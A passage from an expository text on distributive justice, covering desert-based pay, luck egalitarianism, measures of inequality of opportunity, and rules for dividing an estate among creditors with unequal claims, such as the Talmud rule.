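4. So nobody deserves higher pay for contributing more or trying harder.

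Robert Nozick and Alan Zaitchik objected to step 3. If Ana must deserve her skill to deserve her pay, she must deserve whatever produced the skill, and so on back to facts about her birth that nobody could deserve. The principle implies that no one has ever deserved anything, which is harder to believe than that some people deserve some things. The poisoned diners also count against it, since they did not deserve to be ill.

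This defeats the four-step argument, but Rawls may not have meant to make it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates a strong reading, on which letting arbitrary factors like talent determine people's shares is always objectionable, from a weaker one. On the weaker reading, talent alone gives nobody a claim to more, but unequal rewards can be fair if there is some further reason for them. The difference principle supplies one such reason when higher pay for the talented benefits the worst off. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks Rawls rejected only desert that exists before the principles of justice are settled. Once fair rules are in place, people can deserve what those rules promise them.

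So the reply to Rawls shows that undeserved talents could be a basis for deserving more pay, but it takes a further argument to show that they are. Scanlon himself thinks that seemingly plausible claims that people deserve economic benefits are either mistaken or really claims about some other kind of justice.

### Mulligan's meritocracy

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan has tried to supply the missing argument. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), he defends a full theory on which justice consists in giving people what they deserve. He starts from the idea that what people deserve to get out of an enterprise matches what they put into it, and he cites psychological research to show that people widely accept it. He thinks that what people contribute to an economy is the benefit their work brings to others, so they deserve incomes in proportion to that contribution, which marginal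 product roughly measures.

Much of this theory follows from the Aboutness Principle. If Ana gets a job because her uncle owns the firm, or loses one because of her race, the decision depends on something other than how well she can do it. Jobs should therefore go to the best-qualified applicants. If Ana produces more than Ben only because her parents paid for better schooling, part of her extra output is about her parents. Mulligan therefore requires equal opportunity, in a form close to Rawls's, so that people with the same talent and motivation have the same prospects whatever their family's wealth. He doesn't try to cancel differences in talent, because Ana's quick hands are a fact about her even though she didn't choose them.

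If the three workers have had equal opportunities, this theory favours the division by output. That leaves Chloe far short of what she needs to live, and a theory based only on desert contains no other principle of justice that would entitle her to more. Philosophers who find that unacceptable but still think Ana deserves something extra usually treat desert as one consideration among several.

### The house that multiplies wheat

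Behrle attacks this kind of theory with one of its own principles. He accepts, against Sen, that marginal product can measure a worker's importance as a partial cause of the output. Sen showed that no particular chair is the one a given worker built, but we may still be able to say how much difference the worker made. Behrle asks whether the size of that difference is really a fact about the worker, an objection that doesn't rely on Rawls's point about talent.

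In his main example, a hundred workers build a house out of mud and thatch. Each brings a small piece, and no single piece is necessary. The house magically multiplies whatever is put inside it a hundredfold. Ninety-nine of the workers can grow one bushel of wheat each, and the last can grow ten. They put their wheat in the house and end up with 10,900 bushels. The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels and everyone else's is 100, so paying by marginal product gives her ten times as much as anyone else.

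Behrle finds this implausible, because all hundred workers contributed equally to building the house, and without it the last worker would have had only ten bushels. Building the house doesn't count toward anyone's marginal product, since no individual made a difference to it. An objector might answer that the house multiplies everyone's wheat by the same factor, so it cancels out and a ten-to-one split is right. Behrle replies that the workers built the house as well as benefiting from it, and deserve credit for what it adds. If half of the wheat rewards individual marginal products and half is divided equally among the builders, the last worker gets about 555 bushels and the others about 105 each.

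The house example illustrates the division of labour. A television is worth nothing without electricity, shipping, shops and programmes to watch, so a television engineer's marginal product would fall to zero if any one of several large groups stopped work. The engineer also helps those groups, but this does not even out the credit, because an economy depends on having some number of engineers or road menders and rarely on any particular one. Behrle concludes that the extra output belongs to people jointly, and that contribution gives nobody a claim to a larger share of it.

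Behrle makes the same argument about entrepreneurs, whose inventions are worth little unless other people build, transport and maintain things. President Obama had made a similar point about roads and schools, and Mankiw answered that the richest 1% already pay more than a quarter of their income in federal taxes. That is a fair answer to an argument about public spending, but Behrle's argument is about the work other people do, and taxes do not pay for most of that work.

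The argument works better against large inequalities than as a way of calculating shares. Behrle says that a worker's marginal product is mostly due to others, because if ten groups are each essential to it, their combined importance is ten times the worker's own. But we could also count the ten groups as one, which would make the group and the worker equally important. The share of the credit that goes to others depends on how we count them, but it is at least half either way, which challenges the view that people deserve the whole of their marginal product. Behrle does not claim to refute other defences of unequal pay, such as the need for incentives.

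Napoletano (2025), in *Desert or dignity*, goes further and denies that wages are the kind of thing anyone can deserve. When an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same job, for example, Napoletano thinks an appeal to dignity explains the injustice better than the common view that she deserves as much as he does. If so, the woman can object to her treatment without first working out what she or the man contributed.

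### Why desert is not a proportion

Even if we knew exactly what everyone deserved, it would not be obvious how to divide things when there is not enough for everyone to get it. By Aristotle's rule of proportion, if Ana deserves 10 and Ben deserves 20, he should get twice what she gets.

Giving everyone the same ratio of welfare to desert doesn't work when somebody deserves nothing or less than nothing. People can deserve to be badly off if they have done enough harm. Suppose Ana deserves a welfare level of 0 but has 10, and we can't change that. Ben deserves 20, but no level of welfare gives him the same ratio as Ana, because hers requires dividing by zero. If Ana deserves −10, the ratio exists but the results are absurd. When she has −20, which is worse than she deserves, her ratio is 2, so Ben should get 40, which is better than he deserves. When she has 10, which is better than she deserves,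 her ratio is −1, so Ben should get −20 and suffer because she was lucky.

In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan replaced ratios with graphs. Each person has a mountain-shaped graph showing how good it is, from the standpoint of desert, for them to be at each level of welfare. The peak marks the level they deserve. Getting too much is less bad than getting too little by the same amount if the person deserves to do well, and worse if they deserve to suffer. As desert rises, the slope on the "too much" side becomes gentler, which Kagan calls *Bell Motion* because the mountains swing like a bell.

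So far each person's graph concerns only that person. Kagan calls this *noncomparative* desert. Suppose Ana and Ben both deserve 20 and we have 20 units of welfare to divide. If every unit of shortfall is equally bad, then by this measure alone, giving each of them 10 is no better than giving one 20 and the other nothing. Most people would say the equal division is fairer, because the two are equally deserving. *Comparative* desert covers this judgement. Kagan's rule for it is that people should have equal *Y-gaps*, where a person's Y-gap is the vertical distance from the peak of their graph down to the point for their actual welfare.

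The table lists three people and the assumed loss, on their graphs, for each unit of welfare above what they deserve. If the second person is stuck at 10, which is 10 more than he deserves, his Y-gap is 15. The last column gives the welfare level at which each person's Y-gap is 15.

| Welfare deserved | Lost per unit above it | Level that gives a Y-gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
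| 20 | 0.75 | 40 |

All three now do better than they deserve, the most deserving person by the largest amount. The wrongdoer still suffers, though less than he deserves to. The calculation never divides by anyone's desert, so zero and negative values cause no difficulty. But we need to know how steep each slope is as well as where each peak is, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

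Comparative desert also faces the levelling-down objection. If Ana and Ben both deserve 20, but she is stuck at 10 while he has 20, comparative desert would be better satisfied if he dropped to 10. Kagan can answer that noncomparative desert counts against the change, because Ben would then have less than he deserves. Moderate egalitarians give much the same reply, and someone who sees nothing good in Ben's loss will find Kagan's version no more satisfying.

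## Responsibility and equal opportunity

Kagan's graphs work only if we know what everybody deserves. Many egalitarians avoid that question by starting from equal shares and asking what caused any gaps. Like Temkin, they object to gaps caused by things people did not choose, such as their parents' income, but not to gaps caused by people's own choices. Philosophers call this view *luck egalitarianism*, and economists usually talk about *equality of opportunity*.

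Dworkin started the modern debate by separating two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is how a gamble turns out when a person should have seen the risk and could have declined it, such as buying shares. *Brute luck* is how risks turn out when nobody deliberately took them, such as being born blind. Dworkin wanted to compensate people for bad brute luck but hold them responsible for their own tastes and ambitions. Cohen and Arneson thought people should be held responsible only for their genuine choices. If someone can't enjoy beer because his parents raised him on champagne, Dworkin would give him nothing extra, while Cohen might.

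The economist John Roemer gave the view the form that most economists now use. He sorted everything that affects a person's outcome into *circumstances*, for which the person is not responsible, and *effort*, for which they are. Upbringing affects how hard people try, so he ranked each person's effort only among people with the same circumstances. Suppose a girl from a poor family studies 10 hours a week and a girl from a rich family studies 20. They count as trying equally hard if each studies more than 90% of girls from families like hers.

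Luck egalitarianism overlaps with desert, since both can justify paying Ben more than Chloe because he chose to work longer. But on Mulligan's theory Ana also deserves higher pay for her quick hands, whereas luck egalitarians usually count talent as a circumstance, following Rawls's argument that nobody deserves their natural talents. Luck egalitarians also need not think that people deserve more because of their choices. If Ben and Chloe get 400 coins each, someone who believes in desert will say that Ben has too little, while a luck egalitarian may say only that a gap would have been fair. Some luck egalitarians go further and object to the equal pay itself. Franzen, in *What (if anything) is egalitarian about luck egalitarianism?*, sorts them by whether they object to arbitrary disadvantage, arbitrary advantage or arbitrary equality.

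### How much should effort pay?

People who agree about what counts as a circumstance can still disagree about rewards. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and Responsibility*, imagine a society in which a person's welfare is (x + y) × z, where x is their government transfer, y is the advantage of their family background and z is their effort. Background and effort can each be 1 or 3, and a quarter of the people have each combination. The government has an average of 4 per person to hand out. Each cell of the table gives the transfer and then the resulting welfare.

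| | Poor background, low effort | Rich background, low effort | Poor background, high effort | Rich background, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same transfer for all | 4 → 5 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 15 | 4 → 21 |
| Policy A | 5 → 6 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 18 | 3 → 18 |
| Policy B | 2 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 8 → 27 | 6 → 27 |
| Equal welfare | 8 → 9 | 6 → 9 | 2 → 9 | 0 → 9 |

If everyone gets the same transfer, people from rich backgrounds do better than people from poor ones who try equally hard. Policies A and B both remove this effect. Under both, a person's welfare depends only on effort: it is 6 or 18 under A, and 3 or 27 under B. Both therefore satisfy the *compensation principle*, that differences in circumstances should not make people's outcomes unequal. Giving everybody a welfare of 9 also satisfies it, although effort then has no effect on welfare. Equal opportunity in this sense does not determine how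 much more welfare people should get for trying harder.

To choose among these policies we need a *reward principle*, a rule for how outcomes should vary with what people are responsible for. Policy A follows *natural reward*, under which the government compensates for differences in background but leaves the results of effort alone, so two people with the same background get the same transfer. Policy B follows *utilitarian reward*, under which the government removes the effect of background and then maximises total welfare. Average welfare is 15 under B and 12 under A, because a unit of transfer raises welfare three times as much for someone who makes a high effort as for someone who makes a low one.

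Utilitarian reward favours hard workers here only because of the welfare formula. In a variant where people with low welfare gain most from extra resources, Fleurbaey and Maniquet found that the same principle shifts resources towards people who make little effort. They noted that philosophers in this debate seem never to have explicitly defended transfers to people who use their responsibility well. Someone who believes in desert might defend such transfers, but would want them to depend on merit rather than on how efficiently people turn resources into welfare.

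### Why full compensation and neutral reward can conflict

In the first example, one unit of transfer made up for one unit of background, regardless of a person's effort. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's second example changes the formula for welfare to xz + y, so effort now multiplies the transfer but not the background.

| | Poor background, low effort | Rich background, low effort | Poor background, high effort | Rich background, high effort |
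|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 5 → 6 | 3 → 6 | 4.33 → 14 | 3.67 → 14 |
| Natural reward | 4.5 → 5.5 | 3.5 → 6.5 | 4.5 → 14.5 | 3.5 → 13.5 |

No policy can both equalize welfare among people who make the same effort and satisfy natural reward. Among people who make a low effort, those from poor backgrounds need a transfer 2 units larger to catch up with those from rich backgrounds. Among people who make a high effort, each unit of transfer adds 3 to welfare, so an extra two-thirds of a unit is enough. But natural reward requires the same transfer for everyone from the same background, so the difference between the two transfers would have to be both 2 and two-thirds.

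Fleurbaey and Maniquet doubt that compensation should take priority over natural reward. Under compensation, a person from a poor background who makes little effort gets a large transfer partly because their low effort makes transfers less useful to them. The formula could also describe tastes, where z is how much a person cares about transfers compared with background. Full compensation would then treat the same disadvantage as serious for people who mind it a lot and mild for people who don't. A defender of compensation can answer that natural reward leaves some people worse off than others who try equally hard, only because of their families.

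Both policies in the table depend on a reference point. The first makes everybody as well off as they would be with a background of 2 and a transfer of 4. The second sets transfers that would exactly make up for differences in background if everybody's effort were 2. Different reference points give different policies, and somebody has to choose one, as with the reference pack of bread and wine.

The general result is easiest to state in money. Suppose a person's final income is a transfer plus an original income that depends on talent and effort, and the transfers add up to zero. Consider two conditions:

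- People who make the same effort end up with the same income.
- People with the same talent get the same transfer.

A rule can meet both conditions for every possible group of people if and only if original income is the sum of two parts, one depending only on talent and the other only on effort. *Responsibility and Redistribution* (Tungodden, 2001) illustrates why with an example. A talented person earns 100 with high effort and 20 with low effort, while a less talented person earns 80 and 0, so high effort adds 80 for both. In a group with one person for each combination of talent and effort, moving 10 from each talented person to a less talented one leaves 90 for each person with high effort and 10 for each with low effort, which meets both conditions.

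Now suppose the less talented person earns only 70 with high effort. To equalise incomes, their transfer must exceed the other person's by 30 if both make a high effort and by 20 if both make a low effort, so the second condition fails. The workshop has the same problem because talent multiplies the effect of effort. An extra hour adds 3 units if Ana works it and 2 if Chloe does.

One way out is to weaken a condition. The table shows three ways of doing so with Tungodden's second set of numbers.

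| | Talented, high effort | Talented, low effort | Less talented, high effort | Less talented, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original income | 100 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Compensation by group averages | 87.5 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 |
| Reward by group averages | 85 | 10 | 85 | 10 |
| Reward only for what talent does not affect | 82.5 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 |

*Equality and responsibility* (Bosmans and Öztürk, 2021) studies the rules in the second and third rows. In the second, people with the same talent get the same transfer, but only the two talent groups' average incomes are equal. In the third, people who make the same effort have the same income, and no money moves between the effort groups overall, although the two talented people pay different amounts of tax. Tungodden's own rule is in the last row. He argues that a talented person is responsible for working hard but not for being a talented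 person who works hard. High effort adds at least 70 to anyone's income, so people who make it keep that 70, and everything else is shared equally. His rule does not work if talented people gain more than untalented people from extra effort at some levels of effort and less at others.

### A short route to strict equality

In *A liberal egalitarian paradox*, Cappelen and Tungodden (2006) dropped natural reward altogether and still ran into trouble. They proposed four conditions:

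- People who make the same effort end up with the same income.
- People who don't work pay no tax, because a tax would force them to work.
- In at least one situation, somebody ends up with more than an equally talented person who makes less effort.
- If one of two equally talented people ends up with more than the other, this stays true when other people change how much they work.

They assumed that some people are so unproductive that they earn nothing however hard they try, that taxes do not affect effort, and that the rule shares out exactly what people produce. The rule also has to cover every combination of talent and effort. No rule then meets all four conditions. The proof runs as follows:

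1. By the third condition, there is a situation in which one person ends up with more than an equally talented person who works less.
2. Let two unproductive people work exactly as hard as those two. By the first condition they get the same incomes as the original pair, so the harder-working one gets more.
3. Now let everybody else stop working. There is nothing to share, and nobody can be taxed, so everyone ends up with 0.
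4. By the fourth condition the harder-working unproductive person must still get more, which is a contradiction.

Step 3 relies on slightly more than the second condition, which protects only people who don't work. The two unproductive people do work, so the step also assumes that they can't be taxed.

If we give up the third condition and assume there is always someone at each level of talent who does not work, strict equality is the only rule left. Cappelen and Tungodden conclude that egalitarians who won't restrict people's freedom can justify paying more for effort only on grounds of efficiency. They also show that libertarianism, under which everyone keeps what they earn, follows from a different set of conditions, under which people who do not work get nothing and the income gap between two equally talented people never depends on what others do.

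The fourth condition seems the easiest to reject. Dividing the coins in proportion to hours meets the first three and fails the fourth only when nobody has produced anything. It seems fair for an hour's work to earn nothing when there are no coins to divide. The result still limits what a society can promise in advance. If the least productive person adds 1 coin an hour, no rule that meets the other conditions can guarantee everyone more than 1 coin for an extra hour.

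### Estimating inequality of opportunity

Economists who measure inequality of opportunity usually estimate how much of a country's income inequality they can predict from circumstances. They sort people into *types*, groups with the same recorded circumstances, and use one of two methods.

Suppose two people have parents with little schooling and earn 10 and 30, and two others have well-educated parents and earn 30 and 50. The Gini coefficient is 0.25. The first method measures people's prospects before we know their effort, so it replaces each income with the average for the person's type. This gives 20, 20, 40 and 40, with a Gini of 0.167. On this measure, two-thirds of the inequality is inequality of opportunity.

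The second method compares people after we know their effort. It follows Roemer in assuming that people with the same rank in their own type have tried equally hard. It compares the lower earners in each type with each other (10 and 30), then the higher earners (30 and 50). Dividing each income by the average for its rank gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.25. The Gini of these ratios is 0.219, so the share is 88%.

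Surveys leave out many circumstances, and the first method counts everything they leave out as effort. If the person who earns 10 had grown up in a remote village and the others in towns, and the survey had recorded this, there would be three types, with averages of 10, 30 and 40, and the share would rise from 67% to 83%. Leaving out a circumstance merges types and replaces their averages with one, which has the same effect as transfers from richer groups to poorer ones. By the transfer principle, this can lower the index but never raise it, so economists usually call these estimates lower bounds.

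Sampling can also cause the opposite error. If researchers divide a few thousand people into hundreds of types, some types will have high averages by chance, and the method will count that luck as unequal opportunity. *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to limit both errors. Its algorithm tries to find the division into types that best predicts the incomes of people outside the data used to fit it, and its preferred estimates average the results of 200 such divisions. The paper uses only surveys that recorded at least five of seven circumstances: birthplace, sex, ethnicity, and each parent's education and occupation.

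The database covers 72 countries with about two-thirds of the world's population. On average, inequality of opportunity accounts for 40.9% of total inequality, ranging from 18.9% in Denmark in 2011 to 76.7% in South Africa in 2017. The surveys are older than the publication date suggests. The latest American figures, for example, are for 2014.

| Country and year | Gini for income | Share due to circumstances, before effort | Share due to circumstances, after effort |
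|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2017 | 0.610 | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 0.488 | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| India, 2012 | 0.527 | 53.0% | 62.1% |
| China, 2018 | 0.497 | 44.1% | 58.8% |
| United States, 2014 | 0.395 | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Germany, 2019 | 0.279 | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 0.268 | 26.9% | 21.2% |

Circumstances tend to account for a larger share of inequality in more unequal countries. The best single predictor is the father's education in the United States, India and Brazil, birthplace in China and ethnicity in South Africa. These are statistical associations, so they don't show what would happen if a government changed any one of these circumstances.

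The shares also depend heavily on the inequality index. Australia's share is 28% with the Gini but 7% with the mean logarithmic deviation, a close relative of the Theil index. So a statement like "41.6% of American inequality is unfair" means little by itself, though comparing countries on the same index can be informative. The estimates use household incomes, so they miss any inequality between husbands and wives.

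The estimates are lower bounds only for people who agree with Roemer about effort. If poor children work less because of how their parents raised them, his approach counts the resulting gap as inequality of opportunity. In *How Useful is Inequality of Opportunity as a Policy Construct?*, Kanbur and Wagstaff (2014) contrast this with a view they trace to Brian Barry, that people's effort is their own, whatever shaped it. On Barry's view, some of the gap between types is fair, and the usual estimates could be too high. Kanbur and Wagstaff also point out that economists have long divided inequality into parts within and between groups, such as Indian castes, and that much of the newer work does the same thing under a new name. In a column for VoxEU, they warned that focusing on opportunity leads people to keep underestimating the need for government action.

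### People ruined by their own choices

According to the harshness objection, luck egalitarians seem committed to abandoning anyone whose own choices have ruined them. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, describes a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet for a while to feel the wind in his hair. He crashes then and needs a very expensive operation that a helmet would have made unnecessary. If he can't pay, holding him responsible for the full cost means letting him die.

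Kanbur and Wagstaff use an example from the economist Milton Friedman, in which people who start out equal all freely enter a lottery with very unequal prizes. Friedman thought that redistributing the winnings afterwards would amount to denying people the chance to enter the lottery. Kanbur and Wagstaff extend the example so that some of the losers end up destitute. They ask the reader to imagine serving in a soup line and giving each person soup only after learning whether circumstances or lack of effort brought them there. They find this morally repugnant, and conclude that outcomes matter even when opportunities were perfectly equal.

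One reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum whatever they have chosen. The economists François Bourguignon, Francisco Ferreira and Michael Walton want policy to pursue equal opportunity provided that nobody suffers severe deprivation. This deals with the soup line, but it adds a sufficientarian principle to luck egalitarianism, and somebody has to choose the threshold. A luck egalitarian might say instead that we owe the losers soup out of humanity, not fairness. That keeps the theory intact, but the luck egalitarian must then admit that something else should decide the hardest cases. Either way, the soup line shows only that destitution matters, not that the gap between a big winner and a small winner does. Philosophers who think equality is about how people treat one another, discussed later, object to the questioning itself.

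Fleurbaey prefers another reply, that nobody is responsible for bad luck, even in a gamble they chose. The motorcyclist chose to ride without a helmet, but most people who do that get home safely. The economist Julian Le Grand concluded that people should bear only the average consequences of the risks they take. If 1,000 people ride without helmets and one needs an operation costing 200,000 coins, each rider would pay 200 coins and the injured one would get the operation.

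Dworkin objected that if winners had to share their winnings with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy risk could not live as they want to. Fleurbaey accepts that a government may have to allow some gambling for this reason. But he thinks this is a point about policy and does not make the losers responsible for losing, because hardly anyone who likes risk also likes bad luck.

Sharing the cost seems right for the motorcyclist. It is less convincing for a poker game among friends, where the chance of losing is much of the appeal. Sharing also does nothing for someone who knowingly spends every coin they have, because they end up with exactly what they could have expected. Only a guaranteed minimum would help them.

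Choices also affect people who didn't make them. After Friedman's lottery, the winners can pay for better schools than the losers can, a circumstance the children didn't choose. Equalizing the children's opportunities requires taking money from the winners, which conflicts with respecting the parents' choices. Kanbur and Wagstaff think this conflict is a problem for equality of opportunity. A tax on winnings to fund everyone's schools would be a compromise, but the winners would still keep less than they were promised.

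## Dividing too little among people with unequal claims

Promises can also fail because there isn't enough money to keep them all. Suppose a trader dies owing 100 coins to Fay, 200 to Gus and 300 to Hana, and leaves only 200. Nobody disputes the debts, but the creditors need a fair way to divide the money. Economists call this a *claims problem*, or bankruptcy problem. It consists of an amount to divide, called the estate, and claims that add up to more than that amount. A division rule must hand out the whole estate and give nobody more than their claim or less than nothing.

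The game theorist Barry O'Neill gave the problem its modern form in 1982. Four rules get most of the attention:

- The *proportional* rule gives everyone the same percentage of their claim.
- *Constrained equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim.
- *Constrained equal losses* makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody loses more than their claim.
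- The *Talmud rule* depends on whether the estate covers half of the total claims. If it doesn't, everyone gets the same amount, up to half of their claim. If it does, everyone loses the same amount, up to half of their claim.

| Awards to Fay, Gus and Hana | Estate of 200 | Estate of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 66.7, 133.3, 200 |
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 100, 150, 150 |
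| Constrained equal losses | 0, 50, 150 | 33.3, 133.3, 233.3 |
| Talmud | 50, 75, 75 | 50, 125, 225 |

With an estate of 200, the creditors must lose 400 between them. Splitting the loss equally would take about 133 from each, but Fay claimed only 100, so she loses all of it and Gus and Hana lose 150 each.

Our earlier division of 900 coins among Ana, Ben and Chloe, who needed 200, 300 and 700, was also a claims problem. Meeting the smallest needs first was constrained equal awards, meeting the same percentage of each need was the proportional rule, and giving everyone the same shortfall was constrained equal losses. In this case the Talmud rule gives the same result as constrained equal losses, with 100 coins for Ana, 200 for Ben and 600 for Chloe.

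### Where the Talmud's numbers come from

The Mishna, the text on which the Talmud comments, discusses how to divide an estate among three creditors owed 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is worth 100, each creditor gets 33⅓. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first case looks like equal division and the last like proportional division, but the middle one fits neither. Commentators struggled with the passage for centuries, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found an explanation in another passage of the Mishna.

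In that passage, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and they get three-quarters and one-quarter. The person who claims half has conceded the other half, so they split only the half that both claim.

The awards of 50, 75 and 75 follow the same principle for every pair of creditors. Fay and Gus have 125 coins between them. Fay claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to Gus, while Gus concedes nothing. They split the other 100, which leaves Fay with 50 and Gus with 75. The same calculation applies to Fay and Hana. Gus and Hana each claim more than the 150 they have together, so they split it equally. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division that follows this principle for every pair, and that the Talmud rule produces it.

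The three cases in the Mishna don't show by themselves that its author had this rule in mind. In 1861 Piniles proposed a rule that gives the same awards whenever the estate is at most half of the total debt, which covers all three. But his rule would divide the garment five-eighths to three-eighths, so Aumann and Maschler's reading depends on linking the debts to the garment. Some authorities denied that link, because the claims to the garment can't both be valid, whereas the debts all are. Aumann and Maschler accepted this difference but thought the principle could still apply. They seem right about conceding, since Fay has no claim beyond her 100 coins in either setting. The difference matters more for Hana, because the rule treats her claim of 300 on an estate of 200 as a claim of 200. That is natural for a garment, since nobody can own more than all of it, but less so for a loan she really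 made.

### Arguing about conditions instead of rules

Economists often compare rules by general conditions, or *axioms*, that a rule should meet in every case. Five of them are:

- *Equal treatment of equals*: people with equal claims get equal awards.
- *Consistency*: if some people take their awards and leave, applying the rule again to everyone else and the remaining money changes nothing.
- *Composition down*: if the estate turns out smaller than expected, we can either start again or treat the awards already announced as the new claims, and the result is the same.
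- *Composition up*: if the estate turns out larger, we can either start again or divide the extra money according to the unpaid parts of the claims, and the result is the same.
- *Scale invariance*: if all the claims and the estate double, so do the awards.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 2000 that only the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules meet all five conditions (recounted in Schlegel, 2026, *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*). The Talmud rule fails both composition conditions. Suppose the creditors expect 300 coins and the rule awards them 50, 100 and 150, but then 100 coins turn out to be missing. If they divide the remaining 200 using their original claims, they get 50, 75 and 75. If they treat the announced awards as claims, they get 25, 62.5 and 112.5.

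One more condition is enough to separate the three rules that pass. The Talmud rule needs a different list of conditions. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) gives that list and many others.

| Rule | What singles it out |
|---|---|
| Proportional | The five conditions, and nobody can gain by merging or splitting claims |
| Constrained equal awards | The five conditions, and any part of a claim above the size of the estate makes no difference |
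| Constrained equal losses | The five conditions, and it makes no difference if we first give each person whatever would be left after paying everyone else in full |
| Talmud | Consistency, dividing losses in the same way as awards, and, between two people, giving each at least half of their claim or half of the estate, whichever is less |

Suppose the estate is 200 and the rule is constrained equal awards. If Hana transferred her claim to three friends, 100 each, there would be five creditors with 40 coins each, and her side would collect 120 instead of 66.7. Under constrained equal losses, creditors can gain by merging. If Fay and Gus acted as a single creditor with a claim of 300, they would get 100 between them instead of 50. Under the proportional rule, neither splitting nor merging changes the combined amount collected.

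Someone who prefers the proportional rule therefore has to defend the condition about merging and splitting. This is easy for commercial debts, which people can buy and sell. Aumann and Maschler described the thinking behind proportional division as looking at dollars rather than people. The condition is much harder to defend for needs, because Chloe can't transfer part of her need for 700 coins to a friend. Herrero (2000), in *The Three Musketeers*, compared the rules by their axioms to find which real problems each one suits. That seems a better use of the theorems than looking for a single best rule. People who still disagree can then debate one condition at a time and test it on cases.

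The shared conditions are open to dispute as well. Thomson points out that people often mistake scale invariance for a harmless remark about units, as if it said only that dollars and cents should give the same answer. In fact it requires us to treat a shortage of a few coins just like a shortage of millions, and most tax schedules don't work that way. Schlegel proved that if we drop it and keep the other four conditions, the three isolated rules become points on a continuous line. Each rule on the line has a number θ, and a person with claim *c* gets the award *x* that solves

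e^(θ*x*) − 1 = λ(e^(θ*c*) − 1)

where λ is the same for everybody and makes the awards add up to the estate. When θ is 0, the formula no longer works as written, and the rule is the proportional one. Large positive values approach equal losses and large negative values approach equal awards. For an estate of 200, setting θ to 0.01 gives 19.4, 58.7 and 121.9, while −0.01 gives 46.6, 71.3 and 82.1. In 2006 the economist Christopher Chambers had conjectured that no such rules existed between the three.

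All of this assumes that everyone knows the true claims. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) studied what happens when people have to spend money to prove them. An honest person will prove a whole claim only if each extra coin of it brings in at least what it costs to prove, and a liar will inflate a claim only if each false coin brings in more than it costs. When two people divide by the garment principle, each extra coin claimed, up to the size of the estate, brings in half a coin. Both therefore do best to tell the truth if a true coin costs at most half a coin to prove and a false one costs at least half. The researchers also showed that no other reasonably smooth rule for two people works over so wide a range of costs. Under the proportional rule, an extra coin of claim sometimes brings in almost nothing, so honest people may not prove their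 whole claims if proof costs anything.

### A floor with proportional shares above it

Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, proposed a family of rules that mixes proportional division with equal awards. Everyone first gets a fixed floor, or their whole claim if it is smaller. The rules then divide the rest of the estate in proportion to the unpaid parts of the claims. With an estate of 200 and a floor of 50, Fay, Gus and Hana first get 50 each. They split the remaining 50 coins in proportion to their unpaid claims of 50, 150 and 250, so they end up with 55.6, 66.7 and 77.8. A floor of 0 gives the proportional rule, and in this example a floor of 66.7 gives equal awards. The English Premier League divides its broadcasting money in a similar way, with an equal payment to each club and further payments for results.

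For a given floor L, only this rule meets two conditions. Nobody gets less than L unless their claim is less than L, and people with claims above L can't change their combined award by shifting claims among themselves, as long as each claim stays at L or above. Both conditions take L as given, so they don't determine how high the floor should be. Sufficientarians face the same problem in choosing a threshold.

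The mixture also does not satisfy composition up. Suppose the 200 coins arrive as 150 now and 50 later. The creditors get 50 each from the first payment. If they then apply the rule afresh to the second, the floor uses up all of it, and they end up with 66.7 each. Hana would therefore prefer a single payment and Fay two. Recording that the floor has already been paid would solve this.

Shortages often recur, as with water in a drought or food in a refugee camp. In *Historical claims problems* (2025), Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues suggest adding people's past shortfalls to their present claims before applying a division rule. Suppose Ana and Ben each claim 300 coins this week, but there are only 300 to share, and last week Ana fell 200 short and Ben 100 short. Their adjusted claims are 500 and 400, so the proportional rule gives Ana 166.7 coins and Ben 133.3.

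### Broome's theory and the single kidney

So far, "claim" has meant an amount of money. The philosopher John Broome uses the word for any reason, owed to a particular person, to give that person a good. Desert and need can both create claims in this sense. Broome holds that fairness requires claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength. For debts, this is the proportional rule.

This theory covers only fairness, so an outcome can be fair and still be terrible. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that fairness is perfect when people with equal claims all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. If Frankfurt's ten people have equal claims to the 40 units, giving each of them 4 is perfectly fair, and all ten die. Broome can answer that we have reasons other than fairness to keep people alive. One might also say that their claims were to survival and not to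 units, in which case the good can't be divided.

Broome proposed allocating goods that can't be divided through a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney. If their claims are equal, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. If one claim is slightly stronger, the usual practice would be to give that patient the kidney. But as Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) explain in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Broome found it implausible that a patient entitled to an equal chance should have no chance if their claim were slightly weaker. Under his proposal, patients whose claims have strengths of 3 and 2 would have chances of 60% and 40%. He called a patient's chance a surrogate for having their claim satisfied.

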